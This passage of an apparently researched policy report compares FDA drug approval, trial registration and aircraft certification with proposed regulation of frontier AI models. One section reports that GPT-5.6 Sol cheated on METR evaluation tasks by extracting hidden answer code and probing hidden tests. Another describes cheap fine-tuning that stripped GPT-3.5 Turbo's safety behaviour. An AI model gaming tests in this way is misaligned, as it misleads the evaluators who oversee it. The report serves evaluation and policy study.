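After talks with the FDA, the companies dropped the analysis at 32 cases. Infections were rising so fast that the first analysis, in November, covered 94 cases. The final one covered 170, of which 8 were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The roughly 43,000 people who had received injections were split almost equally between the two groups, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. If the vaccine had done nothing, a split this uneven would have been as likely as getting eight heads or fewer in 170 coin tosses, which is less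 than one chance in a trillion trillion.

The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their second dose, and the companies applied on 20 November, once they had that data. An advisory committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention, and the agency authorized the vaccine on 11 December for people aged 16 and over. This was an emergency use authorization, which requires only evidence that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA granted full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up and a more complete review of manufacturing.

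The companies saved time by overlapping trial phases and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They would have lost a great deal of money if it had failed. But they could not speed up the two months of follow-up, and the case count grew quickly only because the epidemic was getting worse.

### What 43,000 people could not show

In early 2021 Israeli health officials noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men who had recently had the vaccine. The FDA added a warning in June, after more than 100 million Americans had received a vaccine of this type. Most patients recovered quickly, and US officials judged that the benefits still outweighed the risk.

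A short calculation explains why the trial had not revealed the problem. Suppose a side effect strikes each person independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* people all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no cases, at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to an AI model that passes *n* independent tests without a failure.

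About 21,700 people received the vaccine in the trial. If none of them had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out only rates above 3 in 21,700, or about 1 in 7,200. In a 2022 study of reports to the US vaccine surveillance system, Oster and colleagues found the highest rate of myocarditis in boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose, at about 1 in 9,400. Even if every vaccinated participant had been a boy of that age, the trial would have produced only two or three cases on average, and it actually included at most a few hundred people aged 16 and 17. Across all ages, Oster and colleagues counted 1,626 cases among some 192 million people who had received either Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine. At that rate, the expected number of cases in the trial's vaccine group would have been about 0.2.

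A trial would need about 28,000 vaccinated boys aged 16 and 17 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of myocarditis. One case would be weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because myocarditis also occurs in people who have not had the vaccine.

An international guideline that the FDA follows recommends testing drugs for long-term use in non-life-threatening conditions on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular reaction, its rate could still be 1 in 500. If none of the 100 develops a particular problem over the year, as many as 3 in 100 patients might still develop it in that time.

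### How many drugs fail, and when

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and estimated that 7.9 per cent of those entering phase 1 ended in approval. About 52 per cent moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 29 per cent from phase 2 to phase 3, and 58 per cent from phase 3 to an application. The FDA eventually approved 91 per cent of the applications. Wong, Siah and Lo put the overall figure at 13.8 per cent in 2019, using different data and methods. On either estimate, most candidates fail long before they reach a final FDA decision. Some are harmful or don't work, but sponsors also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so these figures do not measure how many bad drugs the process keeps out.

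In a 2017 paper, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years after approval. They found 123 safety actions in that time, affecting 71 products, or 32 per cent. Three were withdrawals, 61 were new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and 59 were public safety communications. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval. Actions were more common for products with accelerated approval and, in line with Carpenter's finding, for those approved close to a deadline.

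A safety action doesn't prove that the FDA should have refused the drug. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and most actions were warnings about risks that doctors could manage. But a regulator that stopped monitoring drugs after approval would have missed nearly all of these problems, and general-purpose AI probably needs at least as much monitoring after release.

### The charge of deadly delay

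In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law, which required proof of effectiveness, had done patients more harm than good. New drugs reaching the US market had fallen from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterward. His model of the earlier market predicted no such fall, so he blamed the law. He also found little evidence that the new drugs were better than earlier ones, and concluded that doctors had already been avoiding ineffective drugs.

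The FDA's own review of older drugs contradicts that last conclusion. After 1962 the agency had outside experts examine drugs that it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although companies had been selling them for years. Peltzman probably also blamed the law for too much. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. British rules were looser, so the difference suggests American regulation did real damage, but something else was slowing drug discovery in both countries.

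Critics of the FDA often cite beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. Several were available in Europe in the 1970s but not in the United States, and early signs suggested that they prevented deaths after a heart attack. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In November 1981, timolol became the first beta blocker the FDA approved for preventing such deaths.

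It is harder to say how many of those deaths the FDA caused. Practolol turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, sometimes severely, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on sale in the United States since 1967 for other conditions, so doctors could already prescribe it to heart attack survivors. The first strong evidence came in April 1981, from a Norwegian trial with 1,884 patients in which 98 died on timolol and 152 on placebo. The FDA approved timolol seven months later. Critics can fairly reply that a less cautious agency might have encouraged American companies to run such trials sooner. But the full death toll can be attributed to regulatory delay only if doctors should have acted on the weaker evidence.

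Other heart attack survivors died because doctors acted on weaker evidence. In the 1980s, doctors gave many survivors encainide or flecainide, which the FDA had approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. The treatment made sense because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death. But in a later randomized trial, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

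Peltzman's critique also points to a lasting bias in how the public judges regulators. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress, but people who died waiting for a drug usually can't be identified. The user fees suggest, though, that some of the delay came from understaffing rather than from the standard of proof. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that the FDA reviewed new drugs in a median of 322 days, faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Most of the remaining delay comes from the trials, which the FDA has recently tried to shorten.

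### One trial or two

The 1962 law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the FDA took the plural to mean at least two trials, so that a second could confirm the first. In 1997 Congress expressly allowed it to rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results in a related disease. Single trials have since become normal. According to The Independent, about 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the past five years had only one. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 had most often relied on one study.

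In February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the default would be one pivotal trial, meaning one that supplies the main evidence for approval. A useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of passing two is 2.5 per cent of 2.5 per cent, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, accept that a second trial reduces this risk but say the reduction matters less now that researchers can often show how a drug works in the body. They add that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that each pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second trial if the drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial's endpoint is weak.

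Those odds apply only to useless drugs, so the value of a second trial depends on how many useless drugs reach phase 3. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time, one trial each will produce 90 correct successes and about 22 false ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. Requiring two trials cuts the false successes to fewer than one, but also cuts the correct ones to 81. If 500 of the drugs work, one trial each gives 450 correct successes and about 12 false ones, so less than 3 per cent of the successes are false. A single trial is therefore much more defensible when scientists have good reason beforehand to expect the drug to work.

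A second trial that differs from the first is also less likely to share its hidden flaws, as the FDA notes. It adds participants too, and by the rule of three, halving the number of people tested doubles the rate of harm that can go unseen. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the change. She expected it to matter mostly for common diseases, since the agency already accepted single trials for cancer and rare diseases. Drugs for common diseases could also expose the most people to an unnoticed side effect.

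The June 2026 draft guidance describes two ways to rely on a single trial. The sponsor can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirming evidence from outside it, or run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase data. A highly persuasive trial would typically measure an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, show consistent results across groups of patients and have little missing data. The agency may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first is too small to judge safety.

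Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's nonbinding draft guidance changes. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* points out that the draft never explicitly makes one trial the default and that it leaves reviewers a lot of discretion. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, thinks the draft may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

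Prasad left the agency in April and Makary in May. Kyle Diamantas, who took over the agency, told Congress that two of their other journal articles were not FDA policy (BioSpace, *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*, July). He has now resigned too, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over in December. A phase 3 trial can take years, so a sponsor that relies on the draft and plans only one trial may find that the officials who review it want two.

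## Registering trials and reporting their results

The FDA can compare a drug's failed trials with its successful ones because the sponsor must send it both. For decades doctors and patients did not have the same access, because a company could publish its good results in medical journals and leave the bad ones in the agency's confidential files. Congress eventually required sponsors to report publicly too, a duty people often confuse with the older one to report to the FDA.

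### A confidential duty and a public one

Under the IND, the sponsor must send the FDA its protocol before the trial begins, and the agency does not publish it. A newer requirement is to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by the National Library of Medicine, and to post the results there afterwards.

| | Protocol in the IND | Entry on ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
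| Who can read it | The FDA and the ethics board | Anyone |
| Deadline | Before the trial starts | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Phase 1 drug trials | Covered | Exempt |
| Results | Full data, in the marketing application | Summary tables, usually within a year |
| Sanction | The FDA can stop the trial or refuse the drug | Mainly fines |

Congress ordered the register in 1997 for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the website opened in 2000. Many sponsors did not comply fully. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, recall that GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit in 2004 over unfavourable results linking its antidepressant paroxetine to suicidal thoughts in children. From 2005 the editors of leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its investigators had registered it before enrolling anyone. The law is less strict,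 allowing registration up to 21 days after the first enrolment.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 extended the registration requirement to most trials after phase 1 that test an FDA-regulated product and have some connection to the United States, and it also required sponsors to report results. NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission*, a rule issued in September 2016 that took effect in January 2017, clarified which trials the law covers. It also required results from trials of products that the FDA has not approved, though sponsors can ask to delay reporting them.

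A sponsor registers the trial's purpose, its design, who may take part, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is when investigators take the last measurement they need for the primary outcome. According to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026), the results tables must show how many people started and finished, their characteristics at the outset, their results on each outcome, and their adverse events. The sponsor must also post the full protocol at this point. These rules don't regulate trial design, so a sponsor can register a badly designed trial.

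To enforce the duty, the FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice, which allows 30 days to correct the violation. It can then publish a notice of noncompliance and, after another 30 days, seek a fine. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) gives the maximum fine as $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day they continue.

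### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, measured how much the public record differed from the confidential one. They obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched medical journals for the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable.

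A doctor who read every article would therefore have found 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 per cent. The FDA's figure for all the trials was 51 per cent. The drugs also looked 32 per cent more effective, on average, in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors and researchers had held back the unpublished papers or editors had rejected them.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later paper, gives a slightly less stark picture. It found that only nine of the 74 trials were wholly unpublished, and that another 23 had appeared only in articles that combined several trials. But those articles gave the individual result on the trial's main question for only 22 per cent of such trials, so readers could seldom recover the original finding.

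*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 newer trials and found ten negative trials that journal articles had presented as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or replacing the primary outcome with a secondary one. If investigators measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 2.5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance that a useless drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. FDA reviewers could catch a switched outcome because they had the protocol, which named the primary outcome, but journal readers had nothing to compare the article with.

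### Before and after registration

If investigators had been choosing flattering outcomes, a smaller share of trials should succeed once investigators have to name the main outcome in public. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

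In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, they could have reported nearly half of these trials as successes, close to the earlier trials' success rate of 57 per cent.

Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve results, and the institute took a direct part in designing far more of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparison treatments as an explanation, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed, but they say their study cannot show cause. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, so the investigators could not have registered them at the outset. Registration could still have stopped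 those investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't explain how they designed the trials. The study supports the idea that registration removes false successes, but it doesn't show how much of the fall registration caused.

### A duty that many sponsors ignored

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 registered trials whose results were due under the 2017 rule by September 2019. Sponsors reported 1,722 of them (40.9 per cent) on time and 2,686 (63.8 per cent) either on time or late. Companies did better than universities. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of the trials it sponsored on time.

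In April 2026, the FDA reported that it had found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law probably covers, and that it had written to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about some 3,000 trials (TechTarget, *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*). DeVito and colleagues had earlier found results missing for 36 per cent, so reporting may have improved, but the two counts may not have included the same kinds of trial.

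The FDA rarely goes further than a reminder. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*, it had sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight noncompliance letters since 2021, but had never collected a fine. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October. The letters seem to work. Acceleron, which received the first letter, posted its results after the FDA threatened a fine, and Ocugen posted its results within its 30-day deadline.

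The FDA could not press Acceleron to report by withholding approval, because the company had already abandoned the drug. The FDA has the same problem with studies that sponsors promise to do after approval. An AI developer might likewise neglect to report on a model it had shelved unless somebody enforced the duty separately. The deadline for AI would also have to be shorter. The nonprofit METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Results reported a year after testing would have described an outdated model.

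### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures what it calls a 50% time horizon. It gives a model software tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, then estimates how long a task can be before the model fails half the time. It does this by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *b* controls how steeply success declines. When a model solves nearly all the short tasks, the estimate of *h* depends heavily on a few long ones.

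GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
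|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR had a standing rule of counting cheating as failure, so a protocol would have settled the headline figure at 11.3 hours, but that figure would still not have been trustworthy. METR considers none of the three figures robust, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several long tasks. A fuller protocol could have said in advance how much cheating would void the measurement, and required METR to repair the tasks and run them again.

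Drug trials have a similar difficulty with patients who take another medicine when the test drug isn't working. Under an international guideline that the FDA has adopted, sponsors should decide beforehand how to handle these patients' results. A sponsor may count the patients as failures, for example, or use their results regardless of the extra medicine. The choice depends on what the sponsor wants to know, and making it early prevents the sponsor from picking the answer it likes best.

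The GPT-5.6 Sol report also shows why a public register might matter for AI. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. If METR had registered the evaluation publicly beforehand, outsiders would at least have known that any blocked result was missing.

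### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. A model plays them through a harness, software that shows the model each new situation and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

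ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, also ran the model at six reasoning settings. The scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the first harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the second. OpenAI cited the 99.9 per cent when it launched the model. Many people then compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet did so too. The like-for-like figures, 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, still show a very large improvement.

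OpenAI had argued for different settings before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The company asked testers to use these settings because its own products do. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI made it after seeing a low score. A drug sponsor that thinks it chose the wrong dose can test a better one, but it has to run a new trial and report the old one too.

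A protocol could have specified one harness, one reasoning setting and one main score before anybody ran the model, but it could not have settled which harness was right, because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what a customer can get out of Astra. A test for dangerous capabilities should normally use the strongest set-up a determined user could assemble, since a weak one can make a capable model look harmless. ARC Prize has said it will report and label both results from now on.

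### Registering a test before the model exists

Several recent proposals, all voluntary, would bring this discipline to AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with their models. For some criteria, it accepts a general statement about a group of tests, which saves work but may hide differences between the tests. Because the standard covers reporting, a developer could follow it closely and still choose a scoring rule after seeing the results.

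*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation published a time-stamped plan beforehand, stating the claim they meant to support, the kind of model access they would have, and their criteria for including or excluding tasks. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing the release checks themselves. Its main endpoints are how often a check blocks a safe deployment and how often it lets a risky one through. Both are fixed before any experiment so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to fit the results. The paper contains no experimental results yet.

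A time stamp on a study's plan is useful only if it predates the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the AI systems they test, has a public plan and lists the departures from it. But the paper states only that the plan was time-stamped before the manuscript's release, which doesn't by itself prove that the plan came before the data.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution to this. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026, and committed to testing models that would come out later. They also fixed the rules for which models would qualify, so they couldn't pick a convenient one. They ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, the first model to qualify, and then used five later models to check whether the result lasted. Drug sponsors cannot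 do this because they design a trial around a drug they already have, but AI evaluators can because new models appear every few months and the same test can often run on all of them.

### Leaked questions and unexpected abilities

Registration does not solve the problem of leaked test questions. If the answers were in a model's training data, its score will be inflated however carefully the testers fixed their plan, and publishing the questions in a register would make leaks more likely. Testers could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of questions. Nobody can work out the questions from the string, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string, so the testers could later prove that they had not altered it. They would still need to keep the file secret, and to write new questions if they suspected a leak.

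A plan can also miss an ability that nobody thought to test. Drug investigators reduce this problem by recording every adverse event, whether or not the protocol predicted it. AI testers could similarly keep full records of what a model did and report anything strange separately from the main result. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by looking at how the model had reached its answers. If METR had recorded only whether each answer was correct, the model would have seemed much better at programming.

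## Published designs for an AI approval process and the objections to them

A public register would let outsiders see which tests a developer had planned, but it would not stop the developer from releasing a model that did badly in them. Researchers had already designed schemes in which a regulator could block such a release. Two of them cover a model from the planning of its training to its use by the public. One is based on the FDA's rules for medical software, and the other mainly on American rules for new aircraft.

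### Several gates instead of one

The Ada Lovelace Institute's discussion paper *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws on interviews with 20 experts. Its template is the FDA's oversight of class III medical software, the riskiest kind. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about this software before sale than it does about drugs, and monitors it more closely afterwards.

One published design uses the example of an imaginary program that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. The developer agrees on a trial plan with the FDA, then tests the program on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, hoping to show that it is 98 per cent accurate. With 750 patients, chance would usually move the result by no more than about one percentage point either way. Once the program is on sale, the agency reviews a sample of patient data every six months. The developer needs a new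 approval for any change it did not describe beforehand.

Such a program can hurt people only after the developer has distributed it, so the FDA knows to require approval before distribution. Stein and Dunlop think the right place for an approval gate is less clear for general-purpose models. They want it between the point where a risk originates and the point where it proliferates, meaning that it spreads beyond anyone's control. But if criminals use a model to write code for stealing personal information, the risk may have originated in training, when the model learned to program, or at release, when the developer let it answer such requests. It may have spread through a public chatbot, a leak or another company's product.

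They therefore propose controls at several points:

- Before training, developers would tell the regulator about large training runs and document the data they planned to use. Governments could also keep a register of advanced chips, which usually carry unique numbers, to help find runs that nobody had reported.
- Before general release, the regulator would decide whether the developer could make the model widely available. It would look at outside audits, the developer's own red-teaming and supervised trials with a limited number of users.
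- Before a risky use, a second regulator would have to agree. A company that wanted to put an approved model into an energy system, for example, would apply to the energy regulator, which could rely on the first approval for much of the evidence.
- After release, developers would report incidents and near misses, and would have to suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

The second gate partly solves the problem of testing a general-purpose model for benefit. A company that applies to use the model in a power grid or a hospital has named a use, so a trial can measure whether the model helps. The first gate has to deal with deliberate misuse, because criminals will not apply for approval at the second.

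Stein and Dunlop accept that there were no agreed tests for the first gate in 2023. They would begin with light requirements but make developers disclose a lot of information, then tighten the standard as the regulator learned. They also want developers above a certain size to help fund the regulator, as drug companies do, and compare the staff it would need with the more than 1,000 people at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Light requirements are easier to set up, but a regulator with no clear standard for refusal would probably approve almost everything at first.

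### A veto before the model exists

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, step in earlier. Salvador is especially worried that someone will steal a model's weights before release, so he wants developers to prove that their security is good enough before they start training.

The scheme would cover models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. President Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, and no model had reached it when Salvador wrote. To get authorization to train, the developer would describe the model, its data, the schedule, the safety measures and the datacentres. It would also forecast the model's scores on particular tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each.

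The regulator would compare these forecasts with the model's actual scores. A developer that overestimated the scores would have to pay for security it didn't need, while one that underestimated them might have to stop. If a model was already among the best a third of the way through training and was still likely to improve a great deal, the regulator could order a pause. The forecasts would serve much the same purpose as the investigator's brochure in a drug trial.

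During training, the regulator and the developer would write two documents together. The certification basis, mainly the regulator's work, would list everything the developer had to prove before release. The certification plan, mainly the developer's, would describe an experiment for each requirement. Salvador takes this approach from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft designs in the United States. It requires, for instance, that emergency lights stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32. Salvador imagines that if a model turned out to be able to browse the internet on its own, the regulator might add a condition that it obey the files websites use to mark pages off-limits to automated visitors.

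After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the developer would receive a deployment card stating the conditions for using or releasing the model and the safety measures the developer had to maintain. The requirements would depend on the planned use. For example, a model meant only for trusted employees might face fewer tests for social bias than one meant for the public.

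Salvador doesn't write the list of requirements, which he expects would be longer than his report. This is a large omission because the whole decision depends on the list. He wants each item to be specific enough to test, and the list to be complete enough that any model that passes is safe to release. He recognises that these aims conflict, since very precise requirements can miss something important and still look reassuring. He suggests that early lists favour general principles, but it is harder to design an experiment to test whether a model satisfies a principle.

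### Aircraft or drugs as the template

Salvador thinks the FDA's phases would take too long for AI. He says that approval for each phase can take up to 30 days and that a sponsor has to see the results of one trial before designing the next, so testing lasts for years. Training a frontier model takes only several months. Aircraft makers plan their tests with the FAA while they build the prototype, and he wants AI developers to plan theirs the same way during training.

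He overstates the FDA's part in the delay, since the 30-day wait applies only to the first trial under an IND. Phase 3 takes years mainly because investigators have to recruit thousands of people and wait for results. Evaluators can run many AI tests in days, so a phased process could be fairly quick, except where a test requires watching people use the model for a long time.

Aircraft certification also relies on knowledge that AI researchers don't have. Engineers understand how planes fail well enough to specify what a safe one must do. Pharmacologists often can't predict what a new drug will do in the body, so the FDA has sponsors test it on gradually larger groups of people. Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its design either, so in this respect a frontier model is more like a drug than a plane. Phased trials also limit how many people take a drug while its dangers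 are least understood. Stein and Dunlop would keep some of this protection by letting a small group use the model first. A regulator could combine that with Salvador's authorization to train.

Aviation remains a popular template, and Anthropic has since made its own aviation-style proposal. In the template's favour, Salvador cited American commercial aviation's record in 2024 of two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure predates a collision over Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people, and it excludes crashes abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

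The FAA certified the MAX as a modification of an existing plane. During development, Boeing widened the range of conditions in which the software could act, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about this change. The plane would have been harder to sell if pilots had needed extra simulator training. AI developers would have a similar reason to present a heavily changed model as a small update.

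Under either template, the power to refuse approval would give the regulator information as well as control. Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West highlight the FDA's power to make companies produce information in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. An ordinary disclosure rule covers only what a company already has, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI developers might not record their internal tests in any detail. The FDA can ask for a study that nobody has done and refuse approval until it sees the results. The evidence can also have other uses. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's records of unpublished antidepressant trials to show how misleading the published ones were.

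### What counts as the same model

A regulator also needs to know which product it has approved. Carpenter and Ezell thought that frontier AI in 2024 met this and other conditions for approval poorly. They said this was not "an impossibility result", because new policies or changes in the industry might supply what was missing.

Thousands of patients take the same drug, so the FDA can pool data on how they respond. AI models are much easier to change than drugs. Once a company has fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further on chosen examples) or connected it to new tools, a regulator can't be sure that earlier tests, or reports of harm from other versions, still apply.

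In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. This is a serious problem for any rule that defines a new model by how much work went into changing it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Companies can apply that rule easily, but fine-tuning on ten examples uses far less computing than the threshold.

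Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but leave open how well it will work. A regulator could also require the developer to test the modifications it can foresee. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity through fine-tuning, and measured the result. Such testing is an advance on 2024, and it suits a drug-style application well because the developer does the work and the regulator can check it. But the results cover only the modifications the developer thought of and could make with the methods available at the time.

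Small changes can also add up. The FDA lets many medical devices onto the market because they resemble an earlier one, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paper describes how successive generations have drifted away from the use the agency first approved. A series of AI updates could drift in the same way, so the regulator would do better to compare each update with the last fully tested version than with the update before it.

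### How many developers there are

Carpenter and Ezell were more hopeful about identifying the firms. The companies that made the leading models were well known, and the rising cost of training seemed likely to keep their number small. Large companies can also afford the staff that an approval process demands. Regulation itself also makes companies easier to supervise, because it leads them to set up departments for dealing with regulators, as drug companies and banks have done, and those departments keep records.

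Cheaper training could change this. *Certified Safe* cites Mistral-7B, a model from late 2023 that outscored the best model of 2021 on a widely used exam despite being 40 times smaller. Such progress increases the number of firms the regulator has to watch and makes a threshold based on computing less reliable.

By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token, meaning a word or part of a word, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

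6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computing in the threshold that Salvador adopted. It then built R1 on V3 with comparatively little extra training, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming when it was released in January 2025. Other developers have gone well past the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that xAI used more than four times the threshold to train Grok 3. The threshold was hypothetical in 2024 and would now cover some models, but it would have missed R1, one of the most important models of 2025. It also doesn't count the computing that a model uses to work on each question after training, which developers now rely on heavily to get better answers.

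Salvador would let the regulator add models below the threshold if they had unusual features. That would catch a model like R1 only if the regulator heard about it before release and could act against the company that made it.

Far more companies deploy AI models than develop them. Deployers decide which safeguards to add and who gets access, but Carpenter and Ezell note that they often lack the developer's expertise and private information about the model. Approving only the developer would leave out some decisions that affect safety, while approving every deployer would overload the regulator. Stein and Dunlop's additional approval gate for risky uses is a reasonable compromise.

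### Harms without known rates

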